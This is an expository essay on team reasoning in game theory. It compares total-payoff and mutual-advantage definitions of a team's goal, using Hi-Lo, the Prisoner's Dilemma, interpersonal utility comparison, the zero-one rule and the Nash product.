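# Mutual advantage and total payoff as rival definitions of a team's goal

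## Team reasoning and the goal it needs

Team reasoning is a theory of how people act together when they cannot talk to each other. A person who reasons this way asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does her part. Philosophers and economists developed the theory between the 1960s and the 2000s, largely to explain how people choose in a game so easy that most people see no problem in it.

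In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose Hi or Lo without learning what the other chooses. Each gets 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ. All of this is common knowledge, which means that both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

| | Second player: Hi | Second player: Lo |
|---|---|---|
| First player: Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
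| First player: Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each number is a payoff, which measures how good an outcome is for one player. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff. A joint action consists of one action for each player. In the joint action (Hi, Lo), for example, the first player chooses Hi and the second chooses Lo. Game theorists usually call a joint action a "strategy profile".

### Why best-response reasoning cannot pick Hi

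In standard game theory, each player uses best-response reasoning, which means she forms a belief about what the others will do and takes the action with the highest expected payoff for her given that belief. A joint action is a Nash equilibrium when every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no player can gain by changing her action alone. Hi-Lo has two obvious equilibria, (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo). Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, also list a third, in which each player chooses Hi with probability 1/3 and Lo with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 2/3 each.

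Of the two obvious equilibria, (Lo, Lo) is worse for everybody. Economists express this through Pareto efficiency: an outcome is Pareto efficient if no other available outcome would make some player better off without making another worse off. (Hi, Hi) meets that condition and (Lo, Lo) does not. A player's maximin level, which will matter a good deal later, is the highest payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In Hi-Lo it is 0 for both players, because either choice can meet a mismatch. (That figure is for definite choices. A player who randomised, with Hi one time in three, would average 2/3 against either choice of her partner's; own arithmetic.)

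If the first player tries to reason her way to Hi, she reasons in a circle. Hi is her best choice if the second player chooses it, and he will choose it if he expects her to, but whether he should expect that is what she was trying to work out. The same reasoning supports Lo equally well. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, conclude that one cannot validly derive that a player ought to choose Hi from perfect rationality and common knowledge of it. They acknowledge that many people find this incredible. The players' shared preference for (Hi, Hi) seems to be enough, but nothing in the formal theory makes it a reason for either of them to choose Hi.

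People new to the problem tend to propose one of a few repairs, and Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain why the usual ones fail. In one, the first player has no idea what her partner will do, so she gives each of his choices a probability of one half. Hi is then worth 1 to her and Lo is worth 1/2, so she picks Hi. But her partner knows that she is rational and can follow the same argument, so he would foresee her Hi and choose Hi for certain, which contradicts the even odds she started from. Another repair adds an axiom that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them whenever there is one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed this in 1988 and admitted that it was a stopgap; Harsanyi later dropped it. A third appeals to salience, since (Hi, Hi) stands out from the rest of the table.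 But a player still needs a reason to do her part in the joint action that stands out, and its salience cannot be that reason without circularity.

Karpus and Radzvilas report that real players nonetheless choose Hi over 90% of the time. They cite experiments by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues in which coordinating on Hi paid each player 10 and coordinating on Lo paid each either 9 or 1, depending on the version. This is weaker evidence for team reasoning than it looks. Gold and Sugden concede that most plausible theories of imperfect rationality also predict more Hi than Lo, because Hi goes with higher payoffs. But they object that we should not need a theory of people's mistakes to explain why people get such a simple question right.

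### How team reasoning picks it

Gold and Sugden write the alternative as an argument that a single member of a group can run through in her own head. In slightly simplified form:

1. I belong to the group S.
2. All of us in S think of the group as one agent with one objective, and this is common knowledge among us.
3. All of us want the value of U to be as high as possible, where U is a rule that gives each joint action a single value for the team. This too is common knowledge.
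4. One joint action, A, gives U a higher value than any other does, and we all know this in the same way.
5. So I should do my part of A.

In Hi-Lo the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so it is natural to let U equal the payoff they share. (Hi, Hi) then ranks highest, and each player concludes that she should choose Hi. The regress never starts, because the first player can rank the four joint actions and identify her part in the best one without predicting her partner's choice. She does have to rely on her partner reasoning in the same way, which premises 2 and 3 supply. If S has only one member, as Gold and Sugden point out, the argument reduces to ordinary individual reasoning, so the standard theory is a special case.

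Premise 4 requires a unique best joint action, so the argument gives no guidance when two tie. Premise 3 has a larger gap, because the argument needs some U and none of its steps provides one.

Simply writing concern for the group into each player's payoffs, and leaving the rest of game theory unchanged, cannot replace team reasoning, as Hi-Lo shows. If each player's payoffs are replaced with the team's ranking, so that (Hi, Hi) scores 2, (Lo, Lo) scores 1 and the two mismatches score 0, the result is the table above, with the same equilibria and the same impasse. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, use this argument to separate team reasoning from a mere change of payoffs. Gold and Colman give a more general version. Suppose a player puts weight λ on her own payoff x and weight 1 − λ on her partner's. Since the partner's payoff is also x in every cell of Hi-Lo, her new payoff is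 λx + (1 − λ)x = x, so a complete altruist faces the same table as a complete egoist. A dislike of inequality makes no difference either, because the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell. Team reasoning breaks the impasse by changing who chooses, from two individuals to the pair.

Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, accepts this for the familiar motives but not in general. Changing the payoffs removes (Lo, Lo) as an equilibrium only if a player comes to prefer answering her partner's Lo with Hi, which gives her 0, to answering it with Lo, which gives her 1. Duijf proves that aversion to inequality, weighted concern for the partner and the wish to return kindness cannot produce that preference while keeping (Hi, Hi) as an equilibrium. He then constructs a motive that can. Suppose each player values, besides her own payoff, having taken part in something good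 for the team, measured by the team value of the best joint action compatible with her choice. On this measure Hi always gives her 2, the team value of (Hi, Hi), and Lo gives her only 1. If she puts more weight on this measure than on her own payoff, (Lo, Lo) is no longer an equilibrium.

The construction works, so the claim that no change of payoffs could have the same effect as team reasoning is too strong. The new payoff is odd, though, because the player now values (Hi, Lo) above (Lo, Hi) even though both leave her and her partner with nothing. The added term is also the team's own value for a joint action, which Duijf takes as given. U therefore still has to be specified, whichever side is right about payoffs and agency.

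### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The other standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate (C) or defect (D).

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player: D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Best-response reasoning leads each player to choose D, which yields 3 instead of 2 against C and 1 instead of 0 against D. So (D, D) is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off at (C, C). Each player's maximin level is 1, since D never yields less than that. In experiments where people play the game once, anonymously and for money, between 40 and 50 per cent typically cooperate, according to a survey that Gold and Sugden cite.

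If the team's goal is the largest sum of payoffs, team reasoning leads to (C, C), where the total is 4, compared with 3 if only one player defects and 2 if both do (own arithmetic). The game theorist Ken Binmore has objected that any such conclusion rests on "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". Payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, so a player with these payoffs must want to defect, and if she wants to cooperate, the payoffs are wrong. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs in the table represent what each player wants when she thinks of herself as an individual agent. She may want something different as a member of the pair, and they say Binmore has assumed without argument that only individuals can be agents.

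That reply supports the coherence of team reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperation in the game is still not good evidence that people reason this way, because it has many possible causes. Karpus and Radzvilas imagine the same table with sums of money as its entries. The first player cares only about how much the second one gets, and the second regards any unequal split as no better than getting nothing. Once the payoffs reflect these preferences, (C, C) is the only equilibrium, and the two players will cooperate by each choosing their own best response, without team reasoning.

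In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the case for a change of agency depends on the payoffs. Gold and Sugden use a version that pays 8 each for joint cooperation, 6 each for joint defection, and 10 and 0 when one player defects alone. If both players adopt the group's average as their own payoff, they get 8 for (C, C), 6 for (D, D) and 5 otherwise. This is a variant of Hi-Lo, in which each player's better choice still depends on what the other does. In the table above, the corresponding averages are 2, 1 and 1.5, so C is better whatever the partner does (own arithmetic), and a change of payoffs is enough. The argument for team reasoning rests on Hi-Lo, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is better read as an application of it.

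### Origins, and the question of the goal

The idea began in moral philosophy. Gold and Colman trace the Hi-Lo game to Thomas Schelling in 1960, while Gold and Sugden name David Hodgson, in 1967, as the first to use it. Hodgson was arguing that rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by the rules they follow, does not reduce to act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own consequences. Two act utilitarians stuck at (Lo, Lo) illustrate the difficulty, because they do badly together even though each is doing the best she can given what the other does. Under Donald Regan's "cooperative utilitarianism" of 1980, each person should join with whoever else is willing to cooperate in producing the best results possible, given the behaviour of those who are not cooperating.

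Robert Sugden brought team reasoning into game theory from 1991 onwards. Michael Bacharach developed his own version separately, in a 1999 paper and in a book that Gold and Sugden edited after his death. In *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, a chapter of that book, Bacharach (2006) found it ironic that game theory, so central to the study of coordination, could not explain some of the simplest ways people coordinate.

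Karpus and Gold say that a theory of team reasoning has to explain when people reason as a team and what they try to achieve when they do. Bacharach held that whether a person reasons as a team depends on whether they happen to see the situation as a problem for "us", which features of the game can encourage or discourage. For Sugden, a person may choose to reason as a team, given assurance, meaning reason to believe that the others will also reason as a team and do their part. This dispute is ongoing, but resolving it would not settle what the team is trying to achieve, which is the subject here.

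Accounts of a team's goal fall into two families, which Gold compares in *Team Reasoning*. One, associated with Bacharach, gives the team a utility function that trades the members' interests off against each other, usually by taking the sum or average of their payoffs. The other, associated with Sugden, treats team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, so a joint action is acceptable only if every member gains by it. Karpus and Radzvilas have developed a numerical measure of mutual advantage.

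In Hi-Lo, both the mutual-advantage and total-payoff families of definitions rank (Hi, Hi) first. It has the largest total, 4 against 2 for (Lo, Lo), and gives each player her highest possible payoff. (Lo, Lo) also meets Sugden's condition, so his mutual-advantage approach needs a ranking as well. Gold remarks that in Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma it is fairly obvious what the team should aim at. This makes the two games convenient for explaining team reasoning but poor examples for choosing a goal, since a reader can work through both without noticing that there is a choice.

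A person can play Hi-Lo without writing down the team's goal, U, but someone who builds an agent to coordinate with unfamiliar partners has to specify it. The agent will then apply that U in games where the outcome with the largest total payoff differs from the one where the worst-placed member gains most. If the agent's goal is the largest total and its partner's is mutual gain, each may do its part of a different joint action, and both can end up with an outcome that is best under neither definition. Before the designer can compute the two definitions, she has to know what the numbers in the table stand for, because only total payoff adds them across players.

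## Deciding whether the players' payoffs can be added

The sum of two players' payoffs is meaningful only if a unit of one player's payoff is worth a known amount of the other's. Setting that amount is an interpersonal comparison. Whether a designer can make this comparison depends on what the numbers in the table measure.

### What the numbers may stand for

Payoffs are easiest to add when they are in money. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, says that comparing people's incomes is unproblematic, practical difficulties aside, but may not be morally relevant. Jeremy Bentham once suggested measuring happiness in money, and Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, objects that nobody would think a beggar and a billionaire get equal value from one more dollar. So a total in money is well defined, but the designer still has to explain why the team should aim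 for a large one.

A payoff may also be a score on a shared task. Suppose two couriers care only about how many parcels they deliver between them. Every cell of their table then holds the same number twice, as in Hi-Lo. The designer doesn't need to compare one courier's payoff with the other's, because any positive weights she gives them will rank the joint actions in the same order. This fails if one courier also wants to get home early, because the parcel count then measures their employer's payoff rather than hers.

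Most game theorists use "payoff" to mean a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. According to Binmore, the economist Oskar Morgenstern complained to John von Neumann in the early 1940s that the payoffs in the book they were writing had no proper basis, and von Neumann invented a theory on the spot. The theory measures how much a rational person wants something by the size of the risk she will take to get it. The resulting numbers represent her preferences, including everything she cares about, but do not measure how pleased she would be.

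Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, reads payoffs as a player's interests, as she judges them. Theories of team reasoning start from the thought that it is too restrictive to treat every motive, including concern for other people, as part of an individual's payoff. On Sugden's reading, a player can act against her own payoff without being inconsistent. He attaches no formal significance to comparisons of payoffs between players, although he says it often helps to picture differences in payoff as differences in holdings of money. This picture is harmless in his analysis because he does not add payoffs, but a designer who does add them is assuming that payoffs can be compared between players as money can.

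### How a change of scale moves the largest total

Adding von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is a problem because the observer who constructs them chooses each player's scale arbitrarily. For the first player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, he picks any number for her worst outcome, cooperating alone, and any larger number for her best, defecting alone. Her attitude to gambles then determines the other scores. Suppose he picks 0 and 3, and she is indifferent between mutual cooperation for certain and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of her best outcome and a 1/3 chance of her worst. Mutual cooperation must then score 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2. If he had picked 0 and 9, the same indifference would have given a score of 6 (own arithmetic).

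Neither scale is more correct than the other. Binmore compares utility to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero point and the size of a degree. If u represents a player's preferences, so does any positive affine transformation of it, u′ = au + c, where a is positive and c is any number. The expected value of u′ for a gamble is a times the expected value of u, plus c, so both functions rank all gambles in the same order.

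Karpus and Radzvilas apply it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. They multiply the first player's payoffs by 3 and add 1 to each of the second player's:

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 6, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player: D | 9, 1 | 3, 2 |

The largest total has moved from mutual cooperation to the outcome in which the first player defects and the second cooperates. Neither player's preferences have changed, so one would expect a team to choose the same outcome as before. The totals below show the two changes separately (own arithmetic).

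| Joint action | Original total | First player's payoffs × 3 | Second player's payoffs + 1 | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 4 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| (C, D) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| (D, C) | 3 | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| (D, D) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Only the multiplication can change the order of the totals, because adding 1 to every payoff of one player just adds 1 to every total. List states the general condition that differences in utility are comparable across people only if all their scales share one multiplier, though each scale may have its own added constant. The designer therefore needs to know only how much a gain to one player counts against a loss to the other, not whether the first player is better off than the second.

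She may need only a rough idea of how the players' units compare. If one unit of the first player's original payoff is worth k units of the second's, the total is 2k + 2 when both cooperate, 3k when only the first player defects and 3 when only the second does. Mutual cooperation has the largest total whenever k is between 1/2 and 2 (own arithmetic). Anyone confident that neither player's unit is worth more than twice the other's can therefore add the original payoffs in this game and trust the answer.

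### The zero-one rule

If the designer has no estimate of k, she can fix both ends of every player's scale by convention. The zero-one rule scores each player's worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 1. An outcome with payoff u scores (u − worst) / (best − worst), so any multiplier or constant applied to all of a player's payoffs cancels out. In both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation then scores 2/3 for each player, for a total of 4/3, compared with 1 when only one player defects (own arithmetic).

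In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) gives an argument for the rule that does not appeal to fairness. It assumes that well-being consists only in the satisfaction of preferences. If two people are both at the very bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can be lower than the other. Anyone who says one of them is worse off must be using another idea of well-being. The same reasoning applies to two people at the top. The argument needs scales with a top and a bottom, because on an unbounded scale the distance above and below every outcome is infinite for everybody.

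Hausman thinks the rule gives ethically implausible comparisons, and he treats this as a reason to reject the theory that well-being is preference satisfaction. In a reply with the same title, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub holds that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail.

Karpus and Radzvilas see a close connection between the zero-one rule and their own measure, which scores an outcome by the smallest share of their own possible gains that any player obtains. But Hausman's argument does not apply to their measure, because his scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, while theirs covers only the outcomes of a single game. Hausman explicitly distinguishes his scale from one that scores the best and worst feasible options in a single decision. A player who gets the worst outcome in Hi-Lo has missed a small prize, and the rest of her life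 may be going very well.

Their own defence is different. They accept that the measure equates a unit of one player's advantage with a unit of another's, but say this compares how far each player has advanced towards her favourite outcome, not how well off she is. The players can make that comparison without judging anyone's welfare if they know each other's preferences and the points from which to count gains.

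This seems right as a description. Saying that two people each got two thirds of what they could have got implies nothing about their well-being. But a team has to use these fractions to choose, and choosing means accepting less for one member so that another gets more. The fractions set the rate of exchange between members according to the width of each player's range of outcomes in the game.

### Players with unequal stakes

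Suppose two people are trying to meet and can each go north or south. Their payoffs are in money, each one's utility rises in proportion to her money, and a pound matters equally to both.

| | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both go north | £1.00 | £500 |
| Both go south | £0.40 | £1,000 |
| They miss each other | £0 | £0 |

Under the zero-one rule, north scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and south scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the pair goes north. Compared with going south, the first player gets 60 pence more and the second gets £500 less. The rule gives a penny for the first player the same weight as £10 for the second. Karpus and Radzvilas's measure also selects north, where the smaller of the two fractions is 0.5, compared with 0.4 in the south (own arithmetic).

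The rate of exchange also depends on options that nobody takes. If a third meeting place is added that pays the first player £2 and the second nothing, the first player's range doubles, so her other scores halve. The zero-one totals become 1 for north, 1.2 for south and 1 for the new place (own arithmetic). The pair now goes south, although the payoffs at north and south have not changed.

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Hausman's paper, one commenter applied the objection about stakes to bacteria, saying that the rule seems to imply that moving one bacterium from its worst state to its best is as good as doing the same for a human. Another commenter replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences in a morally relevant sense, but conceded that the rule probably gives animals and humans the same weight.

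Karpus and Radzvilas answer that anyone who says the second player has more at stake is already comparing the two players' welfare. They offer their measure for cases where such comparisons are not meaningful. Where the comparisons are available, they would rescale each player's measure of advantage so that the units match before applying the rule.

Rescaling the gains to pounds works for a total. South is then worth £1,000.40 and north £501, so the pair goes south. It does not work for their own measure of mutual advantage, which looks at the smallest gain. That gain is now £1 in the north and 40 pence in the south, so the pair still goes north. Rescaling can even make matters worse. If north paid the second player only £10, the pair would go south under the original fractions, because the smallest fraction would be 0.4 there and 0.01 in the north. After rescaling, the smallest gain is again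 £1 in the north and 40 pence in the south, so the pair would give up £990 of the second player's money for 60 pence of the first's (own arithmetic). When one player can gain very little in absolute terms, a rule that looks only at the smallest gain lets her gain decide the choice. The proposed repair therefore suits the total-payoff definition better than the mutual-advantage definition it was meant to protect.

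### Where a comparison could come from

People remember Bentham for wanting to add up happiness, but he also wrote that one might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Binmore (2009) quotes the line in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, but disagrees with economists who think different people's utilities can't be compared. He says that if they were right, rational ethics would have little or no content. That is a reason to hope such comparisons are possible, but it doesn't show that anybody can make them.

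Karpus and Radzvilas report Binmore's more substantial suggestion, that humans may have evolved the ability to compare different people's payoffs. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises the theory of fairness behind it, in which people judge what is fair by implicitly working out the agreement they would reach if a random draw were to reassign their identities after the bargaining. Someone who might end up as either party has to weigh a gain in one position against a loss in the other, so she needs a rate of exchange between the two. If Binmore is right, people who share a sense of fairness have such a rate, but an agent that meets a stranger still has to find out what it is.

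List is more sceptical that evidence can settle how people's utilities compare, but less worried about what follows from that. He quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another without anyone being able to tell, provided the difference was the same in every respect. List agrees that observation can't settle the comparison, but says people can still settle it without being arbitrary. They can give certain states of affairs a fixed moral significance, or they can posit a fixed link between utility and something observable. *Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) offers one candidate for the second method, which is to use the smallest difference a person notices as everyone's unit of utility. A designer who uses either method should record that choice, because the evidence about the players did not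 force it.

### Which payoffs a designer can add

| What the numbers are | Whether she can add them |
|---|---|
| Money | Yes, if the goal is money. If the goal is welfare, she must also defend the assumption that a pound matters equally to each player. |
| A shared task score | Yes, though she need not, provided the players care only about the score. |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities | Only after she sets the rate of exchange between the scales. The zero-one rule is one way to set it. |
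| Interests as each player judges them | Only if the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another, and again only at a stated rate. |

A designer who has only each party's ranking of the outcomes should not add their payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player's ranking fits payoffs of 100, 2, 1 and 0 as well as it fits 3, 2, 1 and 0, but using 100 would move the largest total to the outcome where only that player defects (own arithmetic). Counting places in the ranking is no better because, as Hausman points out, the count depends on how one happens to divide up the alternatives.

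Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions: the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, its ranking of two options depends only on the members' views of those two, and no member is a dictator. List notes that replacing the rankings with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities does not help if the scales still can't be compared between members. The zero-one rule avoids this result by violating the second condition, as the example with the third meeting place showed.

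The designer can still narrow down the outcomes of a particular game without adding payoffs. She can discard any outcome that is worse for everybody than some other outcome, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. She can also compare each outcome with a player's maximin level, since that uses only one player's ranking at a time. Sugden says that rankings are enough for his analysis, which leaves out randomised choices. If several outcomes remain, she can ask each player which gambles they would accept and derive utilities from the answers, but she still needs a rate of exchange between the players' utilities to add them.

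## Maximising a team utility: Bacharach's definition

In Bacharach's theory, a team utility function determines how one member's gains are weighed against another's losses. This function is the U in the argument for choosing Hi. *Interactive Team Reasoning* (Bacharach 1999) sets out the theory, and the unfinished *Beyond Individual Choice* (Bacharach 2006) gives a fuller account. Gold and Sugden added two chapters to the latter.

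Bacharach gave the sum of the members' payoffs as one example of a team utility function. His requirements for the function were much weaker, so a team need not maximise the sum, though the theory is easy to read that way.

### Identifying with a group

A team utility function guides a player only if she identifies with the group, which for Bacharach means that she thinks of it as one agent and of her own action as part of what it does. He thought this happened to people without their choosing it. Gold and Sugden explain the process through his idea of a frame, the set of concepts a person uses to think about her situation. If "we" is among those concepts, she can ask, "What should we do?" Bacharach compared framing to seeing the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit. One person can see the Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem for the pair and another as a contest, without either being mistaken.

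Bacharach expected two features of a game to influence which frame a player adopts. The first, strong interdependence, makes players more likely to think of themselves as "we". A game has this feature, roughly, if some Nash equilibrium is worse for every player than another available outcome, as (Lo, Lo) and (D, D) are. The second, the chance to gain by abandoning the team's plan while one's partner sticks to it (double-crossing), makes the "we" frame less likely. The Prisoner's Dilemma offers that chance and Hi-Lo doesn't, so he expected Hi-Lo to produce the "we" frame more reliably. Karpus and Gold list other possible triggers that don't depend on the payoffs: belonging to the same social group, facing a common fate and meeting face to face. They also describe a model by Alessandra Smerilli (2012) in which the temptation to double-cross makes players waver between the two frames.

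Identification affects the team's goal because it determines whose payoffs count. In Bacharach's 1999 paper, a game can have more than one possible team, and which one a player reasons for is a matter of probability. In a three-player game, one player might count everybody's payoffs while another counts only her own and a friend's. They could then aim for different joint actions even though both add payoffs. A designer who tells an agent to maximise the sum of payoffs therefore also has to specify whose payoffs to include.

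### How little the Paretian condition decides

According to Sugden, Bacharach argued that it was reasonable to assume that team utility increases with the members' payoffs. He committed himself only to this assumption, which makes the team's utility function Paretian, meaning that if one outcome is better than another for some member and worse for none, the team ranks it higher. He suggested that the function might also add the payoffs, as utilitarians do, or respect "principles of fairness such as those of Nash's axiomatic bargaining theory".

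The lecture slides *What Is Team Reasoning?* quote a 2000 article in which Sugden saw nothing inconsistent in a group acting on an objective that ranks pubs above wine bars, even though all its members prefer wine bars. The Paretian condition rules out that objective. The slides also quote Bacharach's example of a lifeboat, where everyone wants to reach land as quickly as possible and the group has the same objective. Whenever all the members rank the outcomes in the same way, the Paretian condition gives the team that ranking too, so it is sufficient for Hi-Lo, where both players rank the outcomes in the same way.

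The Pareto condition is much less helpful when the members' interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it puts (C, C) above (D, D), but it does not rank (C, C) against the two outcomes in which only one player defects, or rank those two against each other. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, notes more generally that for any Pareto-efficient joint action, some Paretian team utility function selects it.

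One can build such a function for any Pareto-efficient joint action P by taking the total payoff and adding a large bonus to every joint action that gives each member at least as much as P does. The function is still Paretian, because any joint action that improves on one with the bonus also gets the bonus. Since P is Pareto efficient, only joint actions with the same payoffs as P get the bonus. Suppose P is the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the first player cooperates and the second defects, with payoffs of 0 and 3. With a bonus of 100, P has a value of 103. Mutual cooperation has a value of only 4, because it gives the second player 2 instead of 3 and so does not get the bonus (own arithmetic). This function meets Bacharach's condition, though nobody would propose it as a sensible goal for a team.

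Istrate gives less contrived examples. One rule maximises the sum of expected payoffs, another the expected payoff of the worst-off player, and a third that of the best-off player. He defends the third with the case of parents who make sacrifices for a child. All three rules select from the Pareto-efficient joint actions, and he thinks team reasoning can justify any of the rules.

Most of the content of a team's goal therefore comes from what one adds to the Paretian condition. Karpus and Gold report that Bacharach used the average of the players' payoffs as an example of a team's goal, and that Andrew Colman and colleagues (2008, 2014) and Smerilli later did the same. For a team of fixed size, the average and the sum rank joint actions identically, so Bacharach's example probably explains why the total-payoff definition has become associated with him. However, his theory does not depend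 on the sum being the right goal.

### The Nash product

Sugden thinks the problem of comparing payoffs affects much more than the sum. He argues that any function that gives a value to every joint action must incorporate interpersonal comparisons, unless it applies only to a very narrow class of games. Bacharach's mention of Nash suggests a way to test this claim.

John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining starts from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. The agreement should be Pareto efficient, treat the bargainers alike if their positions are alike, and not depend on the scale chosen for either person's utility. Removing options that the bargainers would not have chosen should not change what they choose. Nash proved that, when the parties can also agree on lotteries, only one rule meets all these conditions. Each party has a fallback, the payoff she gets if there is no agreement,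 and the rule picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. If the payoffs are u₁ and u₂ and the fallbacks are d₁ and d₂, this Nash product is (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

If we multiply all of the first player's payoffs by a positive number a and add c, her fallback changes in the same way, so her gain becomes (au₁ + c) − (ad₁ + c) = a(u₁ − d₁). This multiplies every product by a, so the change of scale doesn't affect the ranking.

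In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player's fallback is her maximin level of 1. The product of the players' gains over their fallbacks is 1 × 1 = 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The team excludes the other two outcomes because each leaves a player below her fallback. The change of scale in the previous section, which tripled the first player's payoffs and added 1 to the second's, raises the fallbacks to 3 and 2. The product is then (6 − 3)(3 − 2) = 3 for mutual cooperation and still 0 for mutual defection (own arithmetic). The team still chooses mutual cooperation, although the change moved the largest total payoff to a different outcome.

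The Nash product also handles options that nobody takes better than the zero-one rule does. If both fallbacks are zero, the product for the two people choosing a meeting place is 1 × 500 = 500 in the north and 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 in the south. Adding a third place, which pays £2 to one of them and nothing to the other, changes neither product, so the pair still goes north (own arithmetic). Under the zero-one rule, they went south once the third place was added.

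Sugden's claim is therefore too strong if it means that the designer needs outside information about how one person's utility compares with another's. She can calculate the product from the table and the fallbacks. But maximising the product still trades one member's interests against another's. It ranks gains of 9 and 2 (product 18) above gains of 4 and 4 (product 16), so one member's gain is halved while the other's more than doubles (own arithmetic). This still compares members' gains, though by proportion, and Sugden's main concern is that Bacharach's theory allows a team to make some members lose so that others gain more. With the maximin level as fallback, maximising the Nash product cannot leave anyone with less than she could have secured alone, but it can leave her with less than she would have got from another joint action.

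The Nash product has problems as a team utility function. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so losses of 3 and 4 would score 12 unless the designer excludes every joint action that leaves a member below her fallback. If the fallbacks are maximin levels, at least one joint action always remains, because nobody falls below her maximin level when everyone plays the action that secures it. The product is also not quite Paretian. Gains of 0 and 5 score the same as gains of 0 and 0, so the designer needs a tie-breaking rule.

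The choice of fallback also affects the result. With fallbacks of 0, payoffs of 5 and 3 have a higher Nash product than payoffs of 3 and 4 (15 against 12). If the second player's fallback rises to 2, the products become 5 and 6, and the ranking reverses (own arithmetic). A designer who uses the Nash product no longer has to compare people's utilities, but she has to specify what each of them would get without the team.

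### Reasons to add payoffs

If the payoffs share a scale, their sum is an attractive goal. It ranks any two joint actions, for any number of players, and needs no fallback. Maximising it also never means choosing a smaller gain to the group over a larger one.

Maximising the total payoff is easiest to defend when a fair draw decides which member takes which position. In a two-player game, each member then expects half of the total, so before the draw both would choose the joint action with the largest total. The argument is weaker if the same member is always in the worse position, since she gives up payoff so that the other can gain and never gains in the same way herself.

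Uncertainty is also simpler to handle with a sum, because the expected total always equals the total of the expected payoffs. The expected Nash product, however, can differ from the product of the expected gains. Suppose a joint action leads to gains of 4 and 0 or of 0 and 4 with equal probability. The product is 0 either way, but each member expects a gain of 2, and 2 × 2 = 4 (own arithmetic). A designer who uses the product therefore has to decide whether to average before or after multiplying, and the two methods may favour different joint actions.

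Maximising the sum is hard to fault when the payoff is a shared task score, such as the two couriers' parcel count, because a larger total never comes at anybody's expense. Most objections to the total-payoff definition don't apply in this case, and neither does the main reason to prefer a rival definition.

Ranking every joint action does not guarantee a single best one. In one of Istrate's games, each player chooses C or S. Each gets 10 if both choose C and 6 if both choose S. If they choose differently, the one who chose S gets 200 and the other gets 100. Two joint actions therefore tie at a total of 300, and the players can't agree on one without communicating. If they randomise separately with the same probabilities, their expected total is at most about 158 (own arithmetic). These two joint actions also tie under the Nash product and any other function that ignores who gets which payoff.

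### When some members may not take part

So far each player has known that her partner also identifies with the team. Gold and Sugden set out how Bacharach relaxed this assumption.

In the simpler case, the members know who is outside the team and what the outsiders will do. They treat those actions as fixed and look for the best combination of their own actions. They still evaluate the outcome for the whole group they identify with, including the people who don't identify with it.

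More often a player does not know whether her partner is in the team. Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has an independent probability ω of identifying with the pair, and defects if she doesn't. The team chooses a protocol, a plan for what each player will do if she turns out to be a member. The team's utility is u_C when both cooperate, u_D when both defect and u_F when only one cooperates.

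Under a protocol that tells both players to cooperate, both will do so with probability ω². Exactly one will cooperate with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither will with probability (1 − ω)². The expected team utility is

ω²u_C + 2ω(1 − ω)u_F + (1 − ω)²u_D.

Telling both players to defect gives u_D for certain. Gold and Sugden show that if u_F is at least as high as u_D, the cooperative protocol is best for every ω above zero. If u_F is lower than u_D, that protocol is best only when ω is high enough.

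Both cases can arise when the team's goal is the average payoff. In the version of the game that pays 10, 8, 6 and 0, where the averages are 8, 6 and 5, team members should cooperate only if ω is at least 1/2. At 1/2, the expected team utility is 2 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 6, the same as for mutual defection. In the version that pays 3, 2, 1 and 0, a lone cooperator raises the average from 1 to 1.5, so team members should cooperate however unlikely their partner is to do the same (own arithmetic).

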